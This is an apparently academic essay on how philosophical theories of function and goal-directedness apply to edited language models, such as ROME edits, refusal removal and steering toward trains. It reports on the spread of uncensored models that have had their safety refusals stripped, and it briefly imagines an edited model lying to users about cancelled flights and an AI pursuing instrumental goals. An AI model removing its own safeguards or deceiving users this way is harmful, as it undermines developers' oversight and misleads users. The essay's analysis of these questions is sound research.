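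Copies of the gene exist in humans presumably because earlier copies made a pigment that helped people's ancestors tell colours apart. Because of this history, the gene still has that function inside a monkey on Millikan's copying condition, so it can malfunction there. In an earlier attempt, three monkeys received a smaller dose of a virus with a stray stretch of DNA near the gene, and their colour sensitivity didn't reliably change. If the stray DNA was the cause, the gene failed to perform its function in an animal that had never had the ability. Neander's definition gives a different result because it refers to the ancestors of the organism that has the part, and these monkeys got the gene from a virus.

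Even the treated monkeys' three-colour vision has some selection history, because some female squirrel monkeys have it naturally. The treated males' mothers or grandmothers may have been among them. It is unclear, though, what selection favoured. Fedigan, Melin and colleagues (2014), in *The Heterozygote Superiority Hypothesis for Polymorphic Color Vision Is Not Supported*, studied wild capuchins, whose colour vision varies in the same way. Earlier genetic work had found that selection maintains the variation, but in up to 26 years of records, females with three-colour vision had no advantage in fertility, in their infants' survival or in their own. Each kind of vision may suit different tasks, since monkeys with two-colour vision are better at spotting camouflaged insects.

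Selection can evidently act on a gene without anyone knowing which of its effects mattered. Similarly, a record that weights copied from a fine-tuned model came from a training run doesn't by itself show what that run rewarded. Anyone judging what the weights were selected for also needs the training examples.

### Retention and competition

All of this assumes that gradient descent is a kind of selection, and Garson's theory makes that assumption easier to test. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) defines a trait's function as the activity that helped it be reproduced or retained over alternatives within a population. The trait doesn't have to be copied, but it must persist at the expense of something else.

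Garson's main example is competition between connections in the brain. If experimenters cover one eye of a newborn kitten for a few months, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Covering both eyes doesn't have this effect, so disuse alone can't be the cause. The active eye's connections displace the inactive eye's, and Garson says the remaining connections acquire the function of carrying visual information. He contrasts this with Hebb's rule, by which neurons that often fire together become more strongly linked. Because the rule strengthens connections without competition, he thinks it creates no new functions and at most amplifies old ones.

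Gradient descent looks at first like Hebb's rule, since it adjusts weights and doesn't discard any. But a language model's possible next words do compete, because their probabilities must add up to 1. A training step that pushes up the correct word's score also pushes down the score of every other word, in proportion to that word's own probability. In the earlier example, where "train" started at 0.02, the pushes might look like this:

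| Next word | Probability | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| train | 0.02 | +0.98 |
| plane | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| bus | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| all others | 0.18 | −0.18 |

The pushes add up to zero, so "train" gains exactly what the other words lose. This supports treating the tendency to output "train" as the winner of a competition, and ROME's search for a value vector involves the same competition between words. It gives less support for assigning functions to individual weights, because one weight can grow without another shrinking. A network that outputs a single number, such as a temperature, has no competing words, so the comparison with Hebb's rule is harder to avoid. Garson's theory covers only biological functions, so applying it to any network goes further than he does.

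Requiring a population also rules out some apparent selection histories. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but Garson denies that hardness is their function, because one rock's survival usually makes no difference to another's. An edit can also persist without being selected. The edits that Glass and colleagues studied survived further training almost intact, but that doesn't show that the training favoured them, because it may have had very little effect on those weights.

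### Copies of edited models

People copy edited models on a large scale. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for models and datasets connected with removing safety training. After GPT-5 sorted 17,727 candidates, the paper counted 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed versions (more than two for every original), 547 merges that combine several models, and 178 malicious datasets. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on the site on 28 February 2026, so uncensored models make up roughly one in 220. Fine-tuning can also produce an uncensored model, so not all of these are weight edits.

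*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the site and found that related models resemble each other more than unrelated ones do. Traits also drift in consistent directions, for example from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. The study took many of these traits from the models' documentation, so it is better evidence that models inherit features from their parents than that people select models for their behaviour.

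Suppose someone removes a model's refusals, and other people make compressed copies of the edited model because it answers everything. By Millikan's copying condition, answering everything is now a function of the disposition in the copies. The first edited model doesn't get this function from the copying, because its disposition existed before anyone copied it. Two models with nearly the same weights can therefore differ in function because one is the original and the other is a copy. Anyone who found the verdict on the twins odd will find this odd too, but both follow from the same principle.

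Copying an edited model counts as selection for its lack of refusals only if people copy it for that reason. An uploader who automatically compresses every new model doesn't choose this one because it lacks refusals, and someone else may want it because it is small enough to run on a laptop. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz, 1999) describes a similar problem in biology. Researchers studying a mouse gene that seemed crucial to the immune system bred mice without it, and most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also helps blood vessels develop. Selection may therefore preserve the gene for its role in blood vessels, regardless of what it does for immunity.

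Developers' choices of model are better evidence. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Many ordinary models were available to these developers, so at least some of them probably chose a model because it doesn't refuse. Developers whose project can have only one default model have to choose one over another, which is closer to the competition that Garson requires than being on a hosting site with room for both kinds.

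Copying an edited model also copies the side effects of the edit. If removing refusals makes a model more optimistic about shares, every copy is likely to inherit the optimism. As long as nobody chooses the model for its optimism, the optimism is a by-product of the copying, just as the heart's thumping is a by-product of its pumping.

Some philosophers would not require competition. Buller distinguishes strong historical theories from weak ones by the role they give to selection, and prefers the weak kind. On a weak theory, it can be enough that a trait helped earlier bearers reproduce and that later ones inherited it, even if there were no rival variants. An edited model that people copied for its answers would then qualify even if they had no alternatives.

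### When a new function begins

A new mutation is the standard biological case of a trait with no history of selection. Suppose a mutation gives one moth better camouflage. On most historical accounts, the camouflage is useful to that moth but does not yet have a function, though philosophers such as Boorse think it has one the first time it helps. The camouflage of the moth's descendants can have a function once selection has favoured it. A trait's usefulness can fail to match its selection history for much longer than one generation. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, note that reading is highly useful to modern humans but is not an adaptation, and that the appendix is an adaptation that no longer helps.

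Godfrey-Smith gives an example in which a trait is useful only by luck. Many invertebrates develop faster in warm conditions and end up smaller. Fruit flies need to be large where the air is dry, to avoid drying out. Where one Middle Eastern population lives, the warm places are humid, so the flies end up the right size. Around Puerto Rico, the warm places are dry, so the same metabolism makes the flies too small. Godfrey-Smith denies that adjusting size to moisture is a function even in the Middle Eastern flies, because it is an unavoidable result of how their bodies work. An edited model's optimism could likewise help an investor in a rising market and hurt one in a falling market, without either effect being its function.

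How far back to look is also in dispute. In 1994, Godfrey-Smith proposed a definition that Schwartz quotes in full. Put simply, a part has the function of doing F if:

- It belongs to a family of parts that resemble each other through copying.
- Members of the family exist now partly because selection favoured earlier members in the recent past.
- Selection favoured them for doing F, thanks to a property that the copying passed on.

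The definition also requires the parts to belong to "biologically real systems", a condition that someone judging AI models would have to drop. The word "recent" is there because a trait's first use may not be its present function. Feathers, for instance, may have spread because they kept animals warm. The restriction to recent selection also explains why vestigial organs have no function although selection once favoured them.

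If only recent selection counts, whether a model's components are malfunctioning after refusal removal can change over time. Just after the edit, the components that used to write to the refusal direction are malfunctioning, because safety training recently selected them for producing refusals. But if people then repeatedly copy the model because it doesn't refuse, those components become vestigial, like the human appendix. They eventually lose the function of producing refusals, so they are no longer malfunctioning, even though nobody has repaired the model.

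Schwartz objects that even an obviously useful trait may not have been under recent selection. If every bird in a species has equally good feathers, selection has no variation to act on. He proposes that for a trait to have the function F, selection must have favoured it for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and doing F must have recently contributed to survival and reproduction. This definition can also be applied to a company that uses one edited model for years without comparing it to another. On Godfrey-Smith's definition, the years of use add no function, because nothing was selected. On Schwartz's, they add one only if some earlier process selected the disposition for the same effect. ROME's search might count as such a process, though people using a model is not literally survival or reproduction.

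A function may have no exact beginning. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss early wings whose use changed from balancing or gathering seeds to gliding. Steve suggests, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that there is no deep fact about when they became wings for gliding. For an edited model, it is easier to establish how many times people have chosen it for a behaviour than when that behaviour gained a function.

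The following checks cover the history of a real edit:

1. Test an earlier checkpoint, if there is one, to see whether the edit released an old disposition or created a new one.
2. List the trained parts that the disposition uses and what training kept each of them for.
3. Find out whether the edit's numbers came from a plain calculation, a search or another trained model.
4. If there was a search or a choice between versions, find out what it rewarded and which prompts it used.
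5. If people copied the model, look for evidence that they did so because of this disposition.
6. Note whether the most recent selection favoured the disposition, opposed it or left it alone.

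## Judging the edited disposition by what the editor intended

Even when an edit has no selection behind it, an editor changed the weights to make the model do something. Most artifacts get their functions from their makers' intentions in this way. The first can opener was for opening cans before anyone had copied it or preferred it to a rival, and that would have been its function even if it had jammed on the first can. An intended function therefore gives even a brand-new disposition a standard it can fail to meet.

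An editor who wants a model to bring up trains can't foresee every conversation in which it will do so, but people often intend things in general terms. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When their bank's software sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either man. The bank's general purpose in sending such messages and the form the customer filled in determine which one. The article argues similarly that because language models were designed to give true answers to questions, their answers can be true or false even if the models have no intentions, much as a thermostat's display can be right or wrong about the temperature.

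### Functions that a new item inherits

Millikan traces even intended functions back to selection. One of her examples of a derived function is a chameleon's skin. Suppose selection favoured a mechanism in chameleons that matches the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. (Biologists now think chameleons change colour largely to signal to each other, but the logic is the same.) On a surface no chameleon has sat on before, the skin may take on a pattern no chameleon has had before. Although the pattern has no history of its own, it has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing patterns that match.

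An editor's intention can play the same role as that mechanism. On Millikan's account, people can form intentions because acting on intentions helped their ancestors bring about what they intended. An intention to make a model talk about trains therefore has the function of bringing that about, and the new disposition inherits this function the first time the model runs.

If the editor tries to make a model talk about trains and it ends up talking about trams, then on this view the habit malfunctions, because its function is still to produce talk of trains. Nobody could discover this by studying the model alone.

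On Millikan's account, the editor's own origins also matter. If Swampman edited a model, his intention would have no function, so the edit could not inherit one. The editor's origins would be irrelevant if intentions conferred functions directly, whatever produced them.

AI editors raise the same problem in practice. Claude worked out the edits in the experiments by Kundu and by Li and colleagues. If Claude has no intentions, the edits could still get a function from the intentions of the researchers, who asked for a network that could, for example, drive a simulated car up a hill. But the researchers had no view beforehand about what any particular weight should do.

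### The dispute over opaque networks

The purpose of a whole model is easier to state than the purpose of one of its parts. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that the components of opaque neural networks have no intended functions. Engineers who train a network don't write its inner workings by hand, so unlike a watchmaker fitting a spring, they lack the beliefs about its components that they would need to intend a component to do anything.

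Iwan Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, replies that people can give a component a function without knowing that it exists. ("Etiological" functions are ones that depend on history, and metasemantics studies what gives words and internal states their content.) ESPP (2026), the programme of that year's European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference in Utrecht, lists the talk for 2 July. Williams defines "deployment functions" in two steps:

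- A system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the system.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next word. Williams illustrates the functions of components with ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. In Williams's view, the minerals had the function of forming the plates because that is how they served that purpose.

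The second step resembles Cummins's causal-role functions, except that Williams starts from what people want the system to do. A part therefore malfunctions when it keeps the system from doing that, and a component misrepresents when it fails to carry the information it is supposed to carry. Selected functions also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, but Williams thinks that deployment functions better fit what interpretability researchers are trying to explain. These researchers usually want to predict failures and make models more useful, so they care about the tasks people now use a model for, which may differ from the ones that shaped it in training. This seems right about their aims, but training history can still help them, because a model that learned to imitate text may repeat a popular misconception because the text did.

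By definition, a component has a function only if it contributes something, so a part that never works seems to have no function to fail at. Cummins faced this difficulty with the heart that has a hole in it. Williams says that a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution. That covers a part that used to do its job and has stopped, but not one that an editor has just inserted and that has never worked.

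The definition may also count too many effects as functions. Suppose an edited model steers people towards trains partly by telling them that their flights are cancelled. The component that produces these lies contributes to the steering, so by the definition it has the function of producing them. Roman builders would have been glad to learn about their minerals, but the editor may be horrified by the lies. Williams could answer that the editor wanted the model to talk about trains honestly, and that lying doesn't contribute to that. But then a component's function depends on limits that the editor may never have thought about.

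Unforeseen means of this kind may be common. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) draws on Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, illustrated by a saw, which must be made of something hard if it is to cut wood. Likewise, if people give an AI system a long-term goal, reaching it requires certain conditions, and the system may tend to secure them whether or not anyone intended it to.

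### What the editor believes about the edited part

Hurshman's reason is weaker for weight edits than for training, because an editor often has beliefs about the component being changed. How much the editor believes about it depends on the editing method.

If the object detector inserted into the simulated agent had never responded to anything, it would have been failing from the first run to do what it was inserted to do. An editor's specific intention can therefore provide a standard where it is hard to get one from Williams's definition. But Claude wrote the program that inserted the detector. If Claude has no beliefs or intentions, then nobody intended that detector in particular, because the researchers understood it too late for their understanding to be a reason for inserting it.

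Someone who inserts a fact with ROME believes that a certain matrix will give a new output for a certain key. The editor may also believe that the layer stored the original fact, which later research gave reasons to doubt. Even if that belief is wrong, the editor still intended the matrix to give the new output. Physicians who bled their patients were wrong about disease, but their lancets were still for letting blood. The safest description of the matrix's intended function is therefore that it produces that output for that key.

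In refusal removal, the editor has a definite belief about the components that write to the refusal direction and wants them to stop. Wanting a part to stop doing something doesn't give it a new function, just as disconnecting a car alarm doesn't give the alarm the function of staying silent. The whole model does get a new intended function, which is to answer what people ask.

An editor using weight arithmetic adds the difference between two trained copies without any view about what any single weight does. Hurshman's reason then applies as strongly as it does to ordinary training, and anyone who wants to assign functions to the parts needs an indirect route like Williams's.

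### The twins and an accidental triplet

The groups that made the trained twin and the edited twin wanted the same thing, so both habits have the same intended function. If neither twin mentions trains when a user asks how to get from Paris to Lyon, both habits have failed, whereas on the historical accounts only the trained twin's habit has. If both twins bring up trains when asked about the travelling salesman problem, both habits have gone beyond what the makers wanted.

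On Hurshman's reasoning, the components behind the trained twin's habit have no intended functions, but the edited twin's components do if its editors knew what they were changing. In that case, the result is the opposite of the one from selection history. On Williams's definition, the components have the same functions in both twins, because each contributes the same thing in both.

Suppose a third model gets the same weights because a faulty memory chip corrupts the original file, so nobody intended its habit. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* considers a more extreme accident, a duplicate of a whole language model that nobody designed or trained, and concludes that its output would not state truths. Williams's definition is broader because it includes use as well as design. If a travel company found the corrupted model and used it to promote trains, the habit would have a deployment function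 from then on.

A side effect can gain a function through use in the same way. The optimism that Fafuła measured after refusal removal has no intended function if the editors wanted only to stop refusals. But an investment fund might adopt the edited model to argue for buying, and the optimism would then serve the fund's purpose.

### When developer, editor and user disagree

Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse harmful requests, an editor removed the refusals, and a user downloaded the edited model only to translate text. The user receives a threatening letter in Polish and asks the model to translate it. Assume the developer wanted the model to refuse to translate texts like this one, and the editor wanted to stop refusals and change nothing else.

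| What the edited model does | By the developer's intention | By the editor's intention | By the user's intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates the letter | Failure | Success | Success |
| Refuses to translate it | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Writes worse computer code than before the edit | Failure | Failure | Irrelevant |

Williams's definition doesn't determine which column to use. Agents designed, altered and used this model for different purposes, so it has several deployment functions at once, and a single translation can be both a success and a failure. These verdicts are consistent as long as we specify whose purpose each one relies on. The same applies to the model's components. Those that used to write to the refusal direction no longer serve the developer's purpose, but they never served the user's, because refusing doesn't help with translation.

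Using a single standard requires choosing whose intention counts. If the developer's intention counts, every successful removal of refusal is a malfunction, even when everyone who now uses the model wants it that way. By the same logic, a chapel that has been converted into a house is failing as a chapel because nobody holds services there.

Letting the last person who altered a thing decide what it is for gives the right answer for the chapel but not for sabotage. If someone cuts a car's brake lines, few people would say that the brakes are now for letting it crash. One could count only alterations by people with a right to make them, such as a stunt driver who disables the brakes on her own car. But then whether an edited model is malfunctioning could depend on the licence the developer released it under, which seems the wrong sort of fact to settle this.

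Judging an edited model by its users' purposes fits Williams's emphasis on current tasks. But a popular model has many users, and a fraudster's purposes would count as much as a translator's. Because those purposes differ, the same file would be working properly on one user's laptop and faulty on another's.

Some of these conflicts are smaller than they look. Fourie describes AI systems as nested artifacts, in which hardware supports computing infrastructure, which supports trained models, which support services within institutions. People can impose a different end at each level, and these ends may agree, conflict or partly overlap. The user's wish for a translator concerns a service on one computer. It conflicts with the developer's wishes about the model only when the user needs a text translated that the developer wanted the model to refuse. The developer and the editor, by contrast,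 want opposite things from the same components.

There seems to be no general rule for choosing whose intention to judge an edited disposition by, but the reason for judging it often settles the choice. Someone checking whether an edit worked needs to know what the editor intended, while someone checking whether a safeguard survived needs to know what the developer intended.

Either person may struggle to find out the editor's aim. *A Teleological Approach to Information Systems Design* warns that when designers lose sight of a product's purpose, it becomes unclear whether the product is working properly. It adds that people use many applications every day without knowing what their authors intended. Someone who downloads a compressed copy of an edited model often doesn't know what the editor intended either. If the editor left no record, an odd behaviour could be a mistake or what the editor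 wanted.

### The model's goal or the editor's

If the editor meant the model to steer people towards trains, then steering is the habit's purpose, but it doesn't follow that the model has the goal of steering them. Fourie compares AI systems to beds. People make beds to sleep on, but nothing in the wood tends towards sleep, and a bed that catches fire burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. An AI system's ends likewise come from outside, through design, training and deployment. Since this argument covers training as well as editing, it can't show that only the trained twin has a goal of its own.

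Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, allows that AI systems can identify and pursue goals, but argues that the systems depend on the human goals and values built into their design. Popa concludes that AI systems can't be morally responsible for what they do. If a model without refusals helps a fraudster, this view directs attention to the people who edited and deployed it. That may well be right about blame, but a model could still have goals without being morally responsible, just as a dog that steals a sausage is trying to get the sausage even though nobody holds it morally responsible.

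The habit's function is also not the same as the editor's goal. Suppose the editor works for a railway and wants a bonus for selling tickets. The editor's goal is the bonus, while the habit's function is to bring up trains. If the editor later loses interest in both, the model still talks about trains exactly as before, so the editor's current wishes are not what directs its behaviour.

People get many of their goals from others. A girl may start the violin only because her parents want her to, and years later practise when they are away and look for a new teacher when the old one retires. By then the goal is hers because of how she acts, even though it began with her parents. An edited model could similarly acquire a goal from its editor, but the editor's intention would explain only where the goal came from.

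The forum post *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* argues that when a device corrects for disturbances, its corrections imply a standard for what counts as an error, in addition to any standard its designers chose. Someone who found a thermostat without its manual could work out from its switching that its target was 19 degrees. An editor may hope that a model will bring conversations back to trains as persistently, but only experiments on the model can show whether it does.

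## Judging the edited disposition by present structure and behaviour

Structural accounts are based only on how a system's parts work together now, what it does and what it would do, so they can't distinguish the trained twin from the edited twin. But they can distinguish between edited models that work differently.

Suppose one editor makes a model talk about trains by adding a constant push towards train-related words. Another editor gives a model a way to track how far a conversation is from trains and to choose replies that bring it closer. Most structural accounts give a reason to treat the two models differently. Selection history and the editors' aims give little reason to do so, because neither habit came from training and both editors wanted the same thing.

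### Contributions to a capacity

Cummins's causal-role functions can build on one another. For example, muscle fibres contribute to the heart's capacity to pump, which contributes to the circulation of blood. A system can have a capacity that nothing has triggered yet, so an inserted component can have a causal-role function before anyone runs the model.

To test for a function in Cummins's sense, an investigator picks a capacity of the edited model, disables a component and checks whether the capacity weakens. The altered weights would pass this test in both the pusher and the tracker, because they contribute to each model's capacity to steer conversations. The test therefore identifies functions without showing whether either model has a goal. Boorse narrows Cummins's idea by counting only contributions to a system's goals, and he takes his notion of a goal from cybernetics, the study of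 feedback and control.

### One outcome from many starting points

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 developed the cybernetic notion in detail. On their approach, goal-directed behaviour combines plasticity, which means reaching the same outcome from different starting points and by different routes, with persistence, which means continuing towards the outcome despite obstacles. A thermostat shows a modest amount of both. It brings a room to 19 degrees from 12 or 17, and does so again after someone opens a window.

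A tester could start conversations with the pusher and the tracker about travel, cooking and tax, then change the subject or say that trains are boring. Suppose the pusher's edit gives every reply a 20% chance of mentioning trains. Over ten replies, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the pusher could look persistent if the tester only counted conversations that reach trains. The tester can tell the two apart by when they mention trains. The tracker mentions them more after the user changes the subject, and less when the user is already talking about trains and there is nothing to correct, while the pusher's chance stays at 20% in both cases. A tester would still need to measure this in real models, because later layers can turn a constant push into one that varies with the context.

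In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran comparable tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model. The model received a maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating the maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference to its performance, which is some evidence of plasticity.

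In other mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched a key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who had seen only the mazes with a locked door would have concluded that the model fetches keys only to reach the goal. Testers should therefore also try an edited habit in situations where it achieves nothing.

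### Behaviour that beliefs and desires explain

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended interpretationism, the view that whether a system has a goal depends on how others can best make sense of it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) write in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, on this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well.

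Lederman and Mahowald consider the suggestion that a language model is only a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to the poet because the original did, whatever the photocopier is like. They show that even new sentences can get their meaning in this way. A simple program that swaps one name for another might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. But language models also seem able to invent a name for a newly created thing and use it to refer to that thing. No earlier text used the name in that way, so the meaning can't simply be copied. Lederman and Mahowald think beliefs, desires and intentions explain this apparent ability more smoothly, so anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should count it as evidence that the models have such states.

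That would be evidence that the model has some goals, but not that it has a goal concerning trains. To attribute a particular goal, an interpreter needs to find behaviour that the goal connects. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a simulated town in which a language model ran a character whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Little besides the party connects these conversations. The tracker might similarly ask where a user grew up, mention the station there and recommend a film set on a sleeper train. The pusher's behaviour has a simpler explanation, which is that train-related words have become more likely.

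Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that Dennett accepts talk of beliefs and desires only where it explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. This requirement applies equally to the edited twin and the trained twin. Only the edited twin comes with a short record of the change that produced its habit, but the twins have the same weights, so any formula that predicts one's replies also predicts the other's.

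Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, combines this approach with the emphasis on plasticity. He treats two conditions as essentially equivalent: it is useful to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals, and the system adapts robustly across a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals. He doubts that language models clearly meet these conditions, because incidental features of a prompt can change the models' behaviour. A habit that mostly disappears when someone rephrases a question, as the edited skills did in Skianis and Likas's experiments, is a poor candidate for a goal under either condition.

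### An internal state that stands for the outcome

Representationalists hold that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents an outcome and guides its behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* illustrates how researchers look for such states with the example of a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Using probes, researchers could predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

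A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. A probe that had learned the rules of Othello could reconstruct the board from a bare record of the moves, even if the model never did so itself. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers also alter the activations that seem to encode a square and check whether the model's next move fits the altered board.

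Arghal and colleagues found stronger evidence that the model has information about the goal than that this information guides its behaviour. Their probe identified around 70% of the squares in a maze correctly, and its top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two squares off. After the model had reasoned about the maze, a separate decoder predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time. The model's moves were also broadly consistent with the map recovered by the probe, including 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze. But when the researchers replaced activations with ones from a maze whose goal was elsewhere, the model's choices changed only if they did this in all layers at once and at particular places in the text.

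The vector that makes the pusher talk about trains is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the conversation. A constant can still represent an outcome, as a thermostat's setting does. The setting represents 19 degrees because the thermostat compares the room's temperature with it and acts on the difference. In an edited model, an investigator should therefore look for a component that makes a similar comparison, one whose activity depends on the gap between the current topic and trains, and whose alteration changes the replies. The tracker has such a component, which the pusher lacks.

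The object detector in the agent that Li and colleagues edited passes part of this test, since it carries information and guides behaviour. But it indicates the agent's present situation, not an outcome the agent has yet to bring about.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a system's choices can be predicted by assuming it pursues a given outcome than by assuming it chooses at random.

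The calculation starts with a utility function U, which says how good each outcome would be. For every level of success, it then finds the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that achieves this level while otherwise being as random as possible. When there is only one choice to make, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(β·U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′, s))

Here s is the situation, U(a, s) is the expected utility of taking action a in it, and the sum covers all the available actions a′. The number β measures how strongly the outcome governs the choice. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. The score of the system's actual policy π is

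MEG = max_β E_π[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and E_π is the average over the choices the system really makes. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model chooses between a reply that leads the user to talk about trains, which has a utility of 1, and one that leads to planes, which has a utility of 0. If the model picks the trains reply 90% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 9, or about 2.20, because π_β then also gives that reply a probability of 0.9. The average log-probability of the model's choices under π_β is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing scores ln ½ = −0.693, so the model's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.368 nats.

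| How often the model picks the train reply | Best β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.082 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.368 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.693 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 0.368 |

The formula doesn't refer to how the policy came about. The twins choose the same replies with the same effects, so they get the same score, and no amount of data would distinguish them.

Comparing a model with random choice can give a misleading measure of what an edit did. If the unedited model already picked the train reply 70% of the time, it scored 0.082, so the edit accounts for only 0.286 of the edited model's 0.368. Scores also add up over successive choices, so a higher score may just mean a longer conversation. Ten such choices at 90% give 3.68.

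The last row of the table shows that a model that avoids trains scores as high as one that seeks them. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, but they also suggest giving worse-than-random policies a negative score. The sign matters for refusal removal, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6% in the experiments by Glass and colleagues. If refusing always withholds harmful information and answering always provides it, the unsigned score for withholding it rises from 0.368 to 0.466, which would wrongly suggest that removing refusals made the models more intent on secrecy. The signed score falls from 0.368 to −0.466. Even the signed score doesn't show that the edited models are trying to spread harmful information, since a general habit of answering questions would produce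 the same number.

The result also depends on which outcomes the tester considers. Any model that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score when it is scored on its own actions, if the tester allows a flexible enough utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. The example above avoids this problem by scoring the model on what the user goes on to discuss.

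Achieving an easy outcome is weaker evidence of a goal than achieving a difficult one. In one simulation, an agent had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. Widening the goal area from one square to four lowered the best policy's score from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have done well. Similarly, if almost any reply about travel gets people talking about trains, a model's success in getting them to do so is little evidence that it has that goal.

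### Whether the choices depend on their effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This excludes a rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it perfectly, because the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

One of their examples is a mouse on ice. It ends up on the side it steps towards with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, these probabilities swap. The mouse gets repeated trials to learn this, and it passes the test if it starts stepping left, whereas if it still steps right,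 its earlier success was only luck.

By this standard, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, because they can no longer adjust after training ends.

Language models are harder to classify because they can respond to information in a prompt even though their weights are fixed. A tester could tell the model that this user changes the subject whenever a reply mentions trains, but starts talking about trains whenever a reply mentions bridges. The tracker should turn to bridges, while the pusher would carry on about trains. This is also a good test for desire under an influential definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. On that definition,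 wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, so someone whose beliefs about what works change should act differently.

The test combines well with the goal-directedness score. Suppose both models in the two-reply example pick the train reply 90% of the time, and the tester then swaps the effects so that this reply leads to planes. The pusher keeps picking it at the same rate, and its signed score falls from 0.368 to −0.368. Once the tracker has learned about the swap, it switches replies and scores 0.368 again. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not hold in situations where the system hasn't been tested, and they suggest applying it under deliberate changes of this kind.

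Kenton and colleagues also allow a system to include the process that created it. The thermostat can't adapt to a heater that cools, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. The thermostat and its design process together are therefore an agent, and so are a trained policy and its training. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

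Both twins pass the test when their makers are included, so including them doesn't favour the trained twin. If mentioning trains had put users off the subject, the group that fine-tuned the model would have chosen different examples, and an editor who knew this would have calculated a different edit. The copy that got the same weights from a faulty memory chip fails, because the chip would have corrupted the file in the same way whatever the effect on conversations. Considering how a system was made therefore separates designed habits from accidental ones. It also brings something like history into an account of present behaviour, although what counts is what the makers would have done under other conditions.

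MacDermott and colleagues object that the method depends on how someone draws the causal model. Kenton and colleagues treat some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that determines where the cheese is, and others as ordinary events, such as where it is today. The same mouse counts as an agent when the causal model includes mechanisms but not when it leaves them out. This is a weakness in an automatic procedure for finding agents, but it matters less to someone testing one edited model, who can state which effects the test changed and how the edited model found out about the changes.

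### Separating ability from effort

A model can fail to reach an outcome because it lacks the skill, which says nothing about whether it has the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula is

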